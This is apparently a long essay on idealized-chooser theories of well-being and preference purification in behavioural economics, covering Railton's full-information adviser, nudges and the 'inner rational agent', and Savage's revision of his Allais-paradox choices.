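The two accounts differ most on authority, and each has a drawback. Brandt's conditions are easier to identify, but it's less clear why Dana should care which of her desires would survive them. Railton can explain why Lonnie should listen to an adviser who doesn't make Lonnie's mistakes, but an observer has to know what counts as a mistake before identifying that adviser. The same trade-off arose between defining "calm" by the clock and defining it as whatever state Dana chooses well in.

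### Whether the adviser's rationality makes the definition circular

Perfect instrumental rationality means pursuing one's ends as well as possible. So it seems we must already know Lonnie's ends to construct Lonnie-Plus, the adviser who was supposed to tell us what those ends should be.

This fails as an objection to the definition's logic. Railton treats rationality as efficiency relative to an agent's own beliefs and desires, so we can say what perfect rationality is without knowing what anyone desires. In the notation of the previous section, the rational planner $r$ returns the best policy for any reward function $R$, and we can specify $r$ completely before asking which $R$ is Lonnie's. The procedure takes his present desires as input and returns the adviser's considered wants, so it isn't circular, even though both are desires.

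The objection is much more serious for an observer who sees only behaviour. To remove someone's lapses, the observer must know which actions were lapses, and so what the person was trying to do. Under the four accounts of Dana's snacks, the lapses range from none of the actions for the changer to all of them for the contrarian. "Remove the lapses" is therefore a different idealization map under each account. It turns a pair $(p, R)$ into $r(R)$, so it needs the reward function as an input, and no record of $\pi$ can provide that. Telling all four Danas about nutrition might change what they want, but they would still start with different reward functions.

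Railton could answer that Lonnie's desires are facts about his psychology and that we don't have to infer them from his behaviour alone. But in a footnote he acknowledges "a deep difficulty" about treating explanations in terms of rationality as purely empirical. When people attribute beliefs and desires to others, they usually follow a principle of charity, preferring attributions that make the other person mostly reasonable. Railton thinks he can overcome the difficulty but doesn't argue for that in the paper. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests the difficulty is large, because a principle of charity is a normative assumption about planners.

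The problem doesn't show in Lonnie's case because Railton specifies his end. Lonnie wants to feel better and settle his stomach, so Lonnie-Plus only has to correct a belief about drinks. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers a harder case. David, also miserable abroad, wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether David-Plus would want him to go depends on whether music is good for David in itself, and it's hard to see which facts would settle that.

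Zhuang argues that every way of settling what David-Plus would want fails. If outsiders can't tell, the account rests on whatever David himself finds good, and so may be circular. If they can tell from David's present desires, his good depends on his state of mind, which Railton's realism rules out. If they can tell only from the desires he would acquire through idealization, it's unclear why those should matter to a man who currently feels nothing for music. The circularity charge is the least convincing, since outsiders' ignorance of the answer doesn't make the definition circular. But Zhuang is right that correcting beliefs about means, which is all Lonnie needs, doesn't show how an adviser would choose David's ends.

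Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a circularity elsewhere, in the step from what the adviser knows to what he wants for the actual person. When John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his want reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if Lonnie-Plus wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for Lonnie, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see Lonnie suffer. The definition therefore seems to need a benevolent adviser, but benevolence means aiming at another person's well-being, which is what Railton set out to define.

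Railton's wording partly answers this. Lonnie-Plus asks what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, so ordinary concern for himself might take the place of benevolence. This works only if becoming fully informed leaves that concern intact, and Railton admits that it might not. He compares the problem to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures, and says that a "perturbation theory" is needed to correct for the disturbance. Shemmer imagines an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require. The adviser would sincerely want his actual self to convert too, but the actual self could reasonably refuse. Shemmer proposes counting only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, but he argues that the resulting notion no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

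### Many vivid ways to present a fact

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argues that "ideally vivid" exposure doesn't pick out a single procedure. His argument has three premises:

1. How a fact affects someone's desires depends on how that person represents it, for example in words or in pictures.
2. The fact itself does not single out one representation as ideal.
3. Different representations, all accurate and vivid, can leave the same person with different desires.

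If these claims are true, there is no single set of desires that a person would have once fully informed. Dana might keep her taste for cake after studying a graph of her blood sugar but lose it after watching a film of herself asleep at her desk, even though both could convey the same information. This objection shows that the ideal conditions are undetermined, which leaves a great many suitable choosers rather than none.

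An adviser with unlimited imagination could represent every fact in every way, but the order in which he did so might still affect him. Railton considers a related worry about his suggestion that we could reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire, as when Lonnie learns about milk. He concedes that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also observes that people whose beliefs become more alike tend to become more alike in their desires, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might fix most of his desires too. This gives the suggestion some support, but people who agree about the facts often still want different things, such as different foods.

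A better reply gives a reason for preferring some representations. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) responds to David Enoch's question of why anyone who grounds value in desire should idealize at all. He argues that information gives the chooser an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure the person is about equally hungry for each one. The tester can do all this without knowing the right answer in advance.

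This principle rules out the film of a pear being digested in Dana's stomach, since it doesn't show her what eating a pear is like. It doesn't settle whether she would choose cake or fruit. Sobel's test requires the person to be equally hungry for every flavour but doesn't specify how hungry. Dana prefers cake if she tastes both foods before lunch, and fruit if she tastes both after lunch. Each tasting accurately shows her what the two foods would be like for her in that state.

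### Whether one person could compare every life

A fully informed adviser has to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable" for this reason. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct it, his argument starts from the claims that a person can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and someone who remembered a thousand lives would not judge them from the standpoint of any of those lives. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane.

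Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to amnesia. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains the argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice instead of peach doesn't give a person new tastes, but choosing between a sympathetic life and a stubbornly obtuse one also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Each life takes a different sort of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could become both sorts would be so changeable that no settled personality would be left to prefer one life to the other.

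If Sobel and Rosati are right, no single chooser exists, and specifying the conditions more precisely won't produce one, so the map $I$ has no policy to return. Sobel's separate "too many voices" objection is that there may be several choosers who disagree. People's outlooks change, so a fully informed Dana of twenty and a fully informed Dana of sixty may give conflicting advice, and the definition doesn't specify the time at which to idealize her.

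Philosophers have tried to defend the single adviser by requiring less of the comparison. Norlin points out that Rosati shows how hard such a person is to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible. Gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* collects several other replies. Gerald Beaulieu argued in 1997 that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate different points of view. Anton Tupa argued in 2006 that the adviser could assess a life by knowing facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell, also in 2006, proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people do with ice cream.

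Gwern blames the premise that the adviser must never make a mistake, which hardly any way of judging lives could satisfy. This is a good reply for someone who wants to *estimate* what is good for Dana. It is harder to use in a definition, because if the adviser's verdict settles what is good, the adviser can't be mistaken about it. Railton can allow mistakes, since he thinks that facts about the person make the verdict true. But he picks out those facts as the ones A+ would use in reaching a view. We can learn from physiology what milk would do to Lonnie, and his wish to feel better explains why that matters. But if two lives would give him different wishes, we would still need to know which wishes count.

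Another option is to accept that some lives are incomparable. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that a good account of well-being might leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of "bald" leaves some heads as borderline cases. Railton likewise allows that several lives could be equally good for someone. This seems right for some choices, but the definition would then not settle many of the large decisions, such as whether to have children, for which people would most like an adviser.

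crazy88 and the co-author instead replace the adviser with a parliament. They imagine simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with each other. No member has to live every life, so the amnesia problem disappears, and the vote combines the conflicting voices. However, somebody has to choose the members and the voting rules, and the post warns that if most possible lives would drive a person mad, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". Its authors offer the parliament as a way for an AI system to estimate a person's values, within the proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition, and they grant that it may fail as an account of what value is.

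The most promising replies don't need an adviser who compares the lives. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that only a person's feelings about a life while leading it count. Eden Lin, in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), similarly appeals to the attitude a person has toward a thing in the possible world where they get it. On such a view, nobody has to be sympathetic and obtuse at once, because we ask how much the sympathetic person likes the sympathetic life and how much the obtuse person likes the obtuse one.

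This avoids Rosati's problem but creates a new one, since we now have to compare the strength of two attitudes that no single person holds. It also still favours one condition, that of having the thing. By that standard, hungry Dana's cake rates highly because she enjoys it very much while she eats it, and so would an addiction that left its victim delighted.

### How much the adviser should know

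Rosati also argues that even if a fully informed adviser is possible, the adviser might lack authority. In Norlin's summary, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser may have emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with her friends to understand how this feels to them. If the woman has no empathy herself, she may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as a chocolate-hater would be to hear that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order the pie. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of what motivates them, so someone who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. This reply does not apply to someone who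 has never wished to be different.

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) traces this difficulty to two plausible intuitions that the theory tries to combine: that a person's good depends on what that person cares about, and that ignorance can make people's wants a poor guide to their good. Lonnie's case fits both, because one fact about dehydration corrects his choice of drink without changing him much. But complete information would take lifetimes to absorb, and the person who had absorbed it might care about very different things. Giving the adviser more information therefore corrects more of the person's ignorance, but may also make the adviser's preferences a worse reflection of what the person cares about.

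There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding information. Loeb observes that judgements about what is good may keep changing as new information arrives. If we stop at the science of the person's own day, what is good for them depends on the century they live in, which is implausible. Loeb's argument therefore shows that the ideal conditions don't settle how much information the chooser has. If human psychology makes complete information impossible, the argument also suggests that there is no fully informed chooser. *Against utilitarianism* answers that the laws of psychology are not laws of physics, and that a sufficiently powerful mind could take in what a human brain cannot. Perhaps it could, but then it is harder to see why what such a mind wants should settle what is good for Dana.

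Norlin suggests stopping earlier, at everything the person is *capable* of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account, since she appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and is free of emotional distress. Dana could actually be in those conditions, and we could ask her about the cake. But we would have to decide whether hunger counts as distress. If it does, only her choice of fruit after lunch has authority; otherwise, a hungry and well-informed Dana may still take the cake, and the definition gives no reason to overrule her.

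## The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Economists face Dana's problem whenever they judge a policy. They traditionally ask how well the policy satisfies people's preferences, and they infer those preferences from choices, which works only if the choices are consistent. Behavioural economists, who bring psychology into economics, have found many inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe the most common response, which is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have preferred without those mistakes, and judge policies by these purified preferences. Purified preferences therefore depend on an idealized chooser, much as Railton's account of a person's good depends on a fully informed adviser.

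### Two prices for one mug

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some students chose between a mug and money at each of a range of prices. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it back at each of the same prices. Both groups had the same options, since every student would leave with either a mug or some money. But the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

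A common explanation is that losses affect people more than equal gains, and only the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the gap between the prices looks irrational. But as Infante and colleagues point out, the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The sellers may have been clinging to mugs they didn't much want, or the choosers may not yet have imagined how much they would like one.

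Suppose one student's valuations match the two medians, and an economist wants to give her either a mug or $5, whichever she prefers. She would take the money as a chooser and keep the mug as a seller. If her preference is constant, one of these choices is a mistake, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

Sometimes the mistake is easy to identify. Energy companies may sell identical products under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would dispute that these customers would rather pay less, so the prices rank the options without relying on the customers' own judgement. No such ranking exists for a mug and $5, or for cake and fruit.

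### What people would choose without limitations

Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) describes a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is in a prominent place. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing what people eat. She can't simply give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to use the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They call this kind of influence a nudge, because it steers people without removing any option or significantly changing what the options cost.

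The customers' actual choices change with the display, so the director needs some other evidence of how they judge their own welfare. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take this to be Thaler and Sunstein's standard of welfare. In the earlier notation, the idealization map $I$ removes a customer's limitations in these four respects and returns what the customer would then choose.

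Complete information raises the difficulties that Loeb and Rosati found with the fully informed adviser. Complete self-control raises another problem, because the director must already know which of a customer's desires matter more. The same problem arises in removing the lapses of Railton's adviser.

The standard also helps the director only if the improved customer would ignore the display. If that customer would take whichever of cake or fruit is in front, either arrangement leads to the choice an ideal reasoner would make, and the standard gives the director no reason to prefer one. Infante and colleagues observe that Thaler and Sunstein assume, without defending it, that the display wouldn't affect this customer. Thaler and Sunstein point out that ordinary people lack Einstein's intellect, the memory of IBM's Big Blue and Gandhi's willpower, but this doesn't show that someone who had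 all three would ignore the display.

### Deleting the suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without a perfect reasoner. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They distinguish the objects a person chooses between from *ancillary conditions*, features of the setting that may affect the choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. In the cafeteria, the foods are objects and their positions are ancillary conditions.

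In their method, the economist first deletes choices made under suspect conditions, meaning conditions that impair a person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out a decision. The economist then applies the criterion to the remaining choices and accepts that some options will be left unranked.

The student with two valuations shows how much the result depends on the first step. At prices below $3.12 she takes the mug in both settings, and at prices above $7.12 she takes the money in both. Between those prices her choices conflict, so the criterion gives no ranking. The mug is worth $3.12 to her if the economist deletes her choices as a seller, and $7.12 if the economist deletes her choices as a chooser. But she understands the offer and can act on her decision in both settings, so there is no obvious reason to delete either set of choices.

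Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains a narrower test for deleting a choice, which Bernheim proposed in 2016. A choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they already had, and would have chosen something else if they had understood correctly. An energy customer who misreads a price list could meet both conditions, but the student with the mug does not, and neither does a cafeteria customer who sees both foods clearly. This test requires fewer assumptions about what counts as an error, but it leaves more options unranked.

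### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues test Thaler and Sunstein's standard on an ordinary man called Joe. Joe takes cream cake when it is in front and fruit when fruit is in front, and each time he would pay a little extra for the food he takes. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Big Blue's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every fact in any publication or database, but is otherwise exactly like Joe, including in his feelings. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really prefers, so the cafeteria director needs to know whether SuperReasoner would also take whichever food is in front.

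None of his powers guarantees that he would ignore the display:

- **Information.** SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts don't tell him how much enjoyment is worth how much health.
- **Intelligence.** He could apply any formula for weighing enjoyment against health, but he needs a formula to apply. Infante and colleagues know of no argument in behavioural economics or the theory of rational choice that a uniquely correct one exists.
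- **Attention.** He notices both foods wherever they stand, but noticing every feature of the options doesn't determine how much weight each feature should get.
- **Self-control.** He can resist an inclination that conflicts with his judgement. If he hasn't judged either food to be better, his inclination doesn't conflict with anything.

SuperReasoner may therefore have no overall judgement about the two foods, but still feel Joe's inclination towards the one in front. Infante and colleagues think he would violate no principle of sound reasoning by acting on that inclination. He can take the cake without believing that being in front makes it better.

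Infante and colleagues use an idea from the economist Michael Bacharach to answer the objection that Joe is inconsistent because he makes opposite choices between the same two foods. Joe may see one choice as "the cake at the front" against "the apple at the back", and the other as "the apple at the front" against "the cake at the back". These are the same choice only if we ignore position, and decision theory has no rule for deciding when two options are the same.

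The equation $r(R) = I(\pi)$ leads to the same conclusion. A reward function can score cake above fruit when the cake is in front and below it otherwise, and a perfectly rational planner with that reward function would always choose according to the display. To exclude this, we have to assume that Joe's preferences don't depend on context, which restricts his reward function, not his planner.

Infante and colleagues admit that Bacharach's idea works less well against the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman defines a preference as a judgement of which option is better, all things considered, and a food's position on the counter ought to be irrelevant to that judgement. On this view, SuperReasoner can't prefer cake in one arrangement and fruit in the other. But Hausman accepts that sound reasoning can leave two options unranked. SuperReasoner may then have no preference between the foods, and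 he can still follow his inclination.

Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. If SuperReasoner valued the two foods exactly equally, a few cents off the fruit would make him choose it wherever it stood. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about flats. Someone may be unable to rank a small flat near nature against a medium-sized one with a short commute, even though a much larger flat with the same short commute would clearly be better than the small one. If she had a complete ranking, there would be an exact size at which she began to prefer the flat with the short commute, but her desires may not determine one.

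A defender could insist that a perfectly rational person must have a complete and consistent ranking, because inconsistency loses money. Someone who keeps changing her mind between two flats, and pays an estate agent a fee each time, ends up poorer and no better housed. Infante and colleagues doubt this argument, because a person can avoid such losses without having consistent preferences. For example, someone who never exchanges what she has will never pay the fees, even though no fixed ranking of the options explains her choices.

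Even if the argument succeeds, the director can't learn from it what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner would have to complete Joe's ranking somehow, perhaps by flipping a coin. If the coin landed on fruit, SuperReasoner would then choose fruit consistently, but nothing about Joe would have made it land that way. Giving the rational planner a fixed rule for ties creates the same problem. Under the alphabetical rule mentioned earlier, a SuperReasoner whose reward function scored the foods equally would always take the cake because C comes before F.

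This argument shows that removing Joe's limitations might not give him a consistent preference, so economists need evidence in each case that it would. Some preferences may not be like Joe's. If he cared so much about his health that any reasonable weighting favored fruit, SuperReasoner would choose fruit in both arrangements.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that economists who purify preferences treat people as if each had an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and has consistent preferences. The shell gives it information and carries out its decisions, but poor attention distorts the information and weak self-control interferes with carrying out the decisions. On this view, purifying Joe's preferences means working out what his inner agent wants, despite the errors the shell introduces.

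In a follow-up, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that the inner agent is just an assumed capacity, so they aren't accusing anyone of believing there is literally a small economist inside Joe. Economists assume that Joe could form context-independent preferences by reasoning without error, even if he never does.

They object that psychology does not support this assumption. A prominent display draws Joe's attention to the cake, and he then gives more weight to its attractions. The same process leads him to choose the fruit when the fruit is in front. A psychologist can explain both choices without calling either pattern of attention correct. In 1996, Kahneman made the related point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

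Psychologists distinguish System 1, the fast and automatic part of thinking, from System 2, the slow and reflective part. System 2 evolved later, and Infante and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps System 1 with difficult problems. If so, it need not be able to make every decision alone or have a complete set of preferences of its own. This is a reason to doubt that System 2 is the inner agent and System 1 the shell, though they might seem to correspond.

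Sunstein writes that it is "psychologically fine to think that choosers have antecedent preferences" that ignorance or bias stops them from satisfying. In a reply that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Robert Sugden says this idea has no basis in psychology.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one could ever identify Joe's reward function from his behaviour alone. Infante and colleagues raise the possibility that he has no context-independent reward function. If they are right, even a complete theory of Joe's brain might not show whether he "really" prefers cake.

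### Regret about a sugar binge

Hausman agreed in 2016 that there are no inner rational agents, but he denied that purifying preferences requires them. He described a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance, occasionally binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterwards. Hausman thinks this Joe would clearly prefer fruit if he were fully rational. The evidence is Joe's concern for his health, his regret and his knowledge of what sugar does, all of which are facts about the actual Joe.

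Infante and colleagues retell the story without the word "binge". Their Joe says health and appearance matter a lot to him, and small pleasures matter too. He generally admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he decides this is an occasion for cake. Later, no longer hungry, he looks at his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for it, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit.

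Regret can therefore depend on the situation as much as choice does. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self may not help either, because his answer may depend on whether he is at the counter or the mirror.

This reply depends on details that weren't in Hausman's example. If Joe wished he could give up cake even while standing at the counter, and never regretted eating fruit, we would have much stronger evidence that he values fruit more. But using that evidence still requires a normative assumption. Gorman and Armstrong listed the one that seems most relevant, that people who say they regret something are usually telling the truth.

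Hausman later changed his mind, and in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) he accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's position does commit them to an inner rational agent. He compares two mistakes. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Correcting that one belief is enough to show that she chose badly by her own preferences. Hausman's friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at dinner on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday. She knew all the relevant facts at the time, so she had no false belief to correct. If people often construct their preferences while choosing, as much research suggests, Mary may not have had a settled preference on Tuesday.

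Hausman would instead judge Mary's choice by rules of thumb, for example that overeating is usually harmful and that it is better to be healthy. He thinks these rules justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, because customers who want cake can still take it. This approach gives the director a usable answer, but it no longer defines what is good for Mary by what she would choose.

### Consistency without an inner agent

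Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to define purified preferences without an inner agent. He distinguishes *procedural rationality*, which depends on how a person arrived at their attitudes, for example by reasoning correctly, from *structural rationality*, which depends only on how the attitudes fit together. Suppose a billionaire offers you enough money to save humanity if you believe that $p$ is true, that $p$ implies $q$, and that $q$ is false. Good reasoning might lead you to accept, but there would still be something irrational about holding all three beliefs.

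Beck considers the inner rational agent a procedural idea, since the agent produces preferences by a special process. His own definition is purely structural. A person's purified preferences are those of a structurally rational version of that person whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to the actual ones. This definition doesn't require anyone to explain how the person formed those attitudes or to find a hidden reasoner.

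In the case of Hausman's Joe, the definition starts from four attitudes. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, believes that the choice is up to him, and intends to take the cake. Beck uses the philosopher John Broome's requirement that someone who intends an end, and believes that some means is necessary for it and up to them, must also intend the means. Joe violates this requirement, but would satisfy it if he replaced his intention to take cake with an intention to take fruit.

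Dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy would also make him structurally rational. Each repair changes one intention, so the version of Joe who wants fruit and the version who wants cake may be equally close to the real one. Beck notes that dropping the health intention could create conflicts with Joe's other attitudes, which would favour the version who wants fruit. But he grants that several structurally rational versions of a person can often be equally close. It is also unclear how to measure closeness. Someone who believes that there are fewer than nine planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than eleven, and it's hard to say how many beliefs that is. Beck suggests counting the changes we would have to make instead of the attitudes they affect.

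To break a tie, Beck appeals to the common belief that health is generally good for people. He can do this because he treats purified preferences as evidence of what is good for Joe, not as what makes it good. As he recognizes, someone who thinks welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences can't break the tie this way. The same limit applies if we define what Joe values by his ideal choice, because we then can't use an independent fact about his good to select the ideal.

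### When rationality leaves several answers

Thoma argues that this problem doesn't depend on how we measure closeness. She grants that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. The "precision fallacy" is to conclude from this that economists can measure everyone's welfare as if people already had such preferences.

She describes someone choosing among three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
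|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Near |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

The person wants space, a short commute and nature nearby, and prefers whichever flat is better in more of these respects. D beats C on space and commute, E beats D on space and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Her preferences therefore go in a circle, and rationality requires her to change at least one of them. But reversing the first would make C the best flat, reversing the second would make D the best, and reversing the third would make E the best. If neither rationality nor her desires favour one change over the others, it is indeterminate which flat is best for her. Thoma finds similar indeterminacy in the Allais choices between gambles.

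An economist who still reports a single answer must have got it from somewhere else, and Thoma suspects that it often comes from the economist's own values. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, even when their desires may be compatible with either option.

Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because their criterion can leave options unranked. In an earlier paper, she defends their approach by basing a person's interests on their desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. If a person chooses the same option under all the conditions that remain, this suggests that their desires clearly favour it. If their choices conflict and they haven't misunderstood anything, their desires may not settle which option is better. On this account, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't need an inner agent,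 but it may still rank the wrong option higher if a person makes the same mistake under every condition and Bernheim's test doesn't detect it.

Abrahamson (2024) also thinks economists can keep the idea of true preferences if they investigate the source of each context-dependent choice. Correcting Joe's choice seems reasonable if he took the cake because it hid the fruit from view, but not if he saw both and had no settled ranking. This approach is more promising than treating every inconsistency as an error, although someone still has to decide which sources count as errors.

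### The three questions

The economists' definitions answer the three questions as follows.

| Question | Thaler and Sunstein | Bernheim and Rangel | Beck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conditions does the definition favour? | Full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control | All conditions except suspect ones | Structurally rational attitudes, as close as possible to the actual ones |
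| What makes a choice in those conditions authoritative? | The chooser has no limitations that cause errors | The person actually made it, and the economist found no reason to delete it | Preferences that fit together are better evidence of a person's good |
| What carries the result to other conditions? | An assumption that the improved person's preferences don't depend on context | Agreement among the remaining choices; without it, there is no ranking | An assumption that what is good for the structurally rational version is also good for the actual person |

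The answers to the third question differ most in what we must assume about Joe. Thaler and Sunstein must assume he has a context-independent preference that he would reveal if he reasoned perfectly. Bernheim and Rangel don't need that assumption, but they can't tell the director where to put the cake. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, find a similar division across the field. They argue that approaches differ mainly in whether economists infer the preferences that matter for welfare by assuming context-independence or consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices have authority.

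## Experiments that measure what better-placed choosers choose

SuperReasoner is imaginary, so Infante and colleagues could only argue about which food he would choose. Other researchers use real people in place of an idealized chooser. Some ask a person to choose, give that person something to think about, and ask again. Others study people who already know more, such as pharmacists buying painkillers. Both designs record actual choices, which can serve as $I(\pi)$, the idealized chooser's policy. Inferring the original person's values from those choices requires a further premise.

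### Savage's second answer

At a conference lunch in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between hypothetical gambles. Savage was there to present his theory that a rational person maximizes expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct Savage's response using the dollar amounts from his own account.

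| Choice | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. A guaranteed fortune seems too good to risk for a larger one, but when the chances of winning are 11 and 10 per cent, the larger prize seems worth the slightly lower chance.

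His own theory rules out this pair of choices. Let $u(x)$ be the utility of winning $x$ million dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

$$u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(0.5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0.5)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 gives exactly the opposite inequality, so no utilities fit both choices.

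Savage then imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would produce the same chances.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he ignored them. With the other eleven tickets, both choices are between a sure $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answer.

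The rule he followed, that outcomes two options share should not affect the choice between them, is known as the sure-thing principle. The corresponding rule for probabilities is the independence axiom. (An axiom here is a rule that a theory of rational choice requires people's choices to follow.)

It is hard to say what error Savage made. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he knew all the prizes and probabilities, made no mistake in reasoning, and did not act against his better judgement. He changed his mind because he looked at the gambles differently. Percentages draw attention to how close 89 is to 90, while the ticket table draws attention to ticket 1, on which one gamble pays a fortune and the other pays nothing. Savage trusted the table more, unsurprisingly, since his theory describes every option in that form. Someone who had never studied the theory might follow each step, end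 up feeling both preferences, and have no reason to favor the one the table produced.

Anyone who treats Savage's table as just another way of writing the gambles has already accepted part of his theory. Gamble 4 could pay out on tickets 12 to 21 instead of 2 to 11. Its chances would be the same, but the two choices would no longer match on the first eleven tickets. Savage's theory implies that this rearrangement makes no difference.

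Savage gave an everyday example of the same kind of error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because that seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend that much on a radio. Savage took the first inclination to be the mistake. But Dietrich and colleagues note that the mistake could instead be that people are too sensitive to small sums considered in isolation. As with the two prices for the mug, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which inclination to correct.

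### Giving people arguments on both sides

Savage's revision is evidence of what he values only if he was correcting himself rather than just persuading himself. One way to check is to see whether an argument for the opposite conclusion would have been just as persuasive.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would change their choices after reading an argument against them. They gave Allais's problem to 29 people, with no real money at stake, and 59 per cent made the same choices Savage had first made, which violate the sure-thing principle. These participants then read an argument for the principle by a fictional Dr S, while those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. When they could choose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive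 than Dr S's.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had different participants rate the two arguments before making any choices. These participants tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose as Savage's theory recommends. The samples were too small to prove much, but the results suggest that what people choose after reflection may depend on whether they reflect before or after their first choice.

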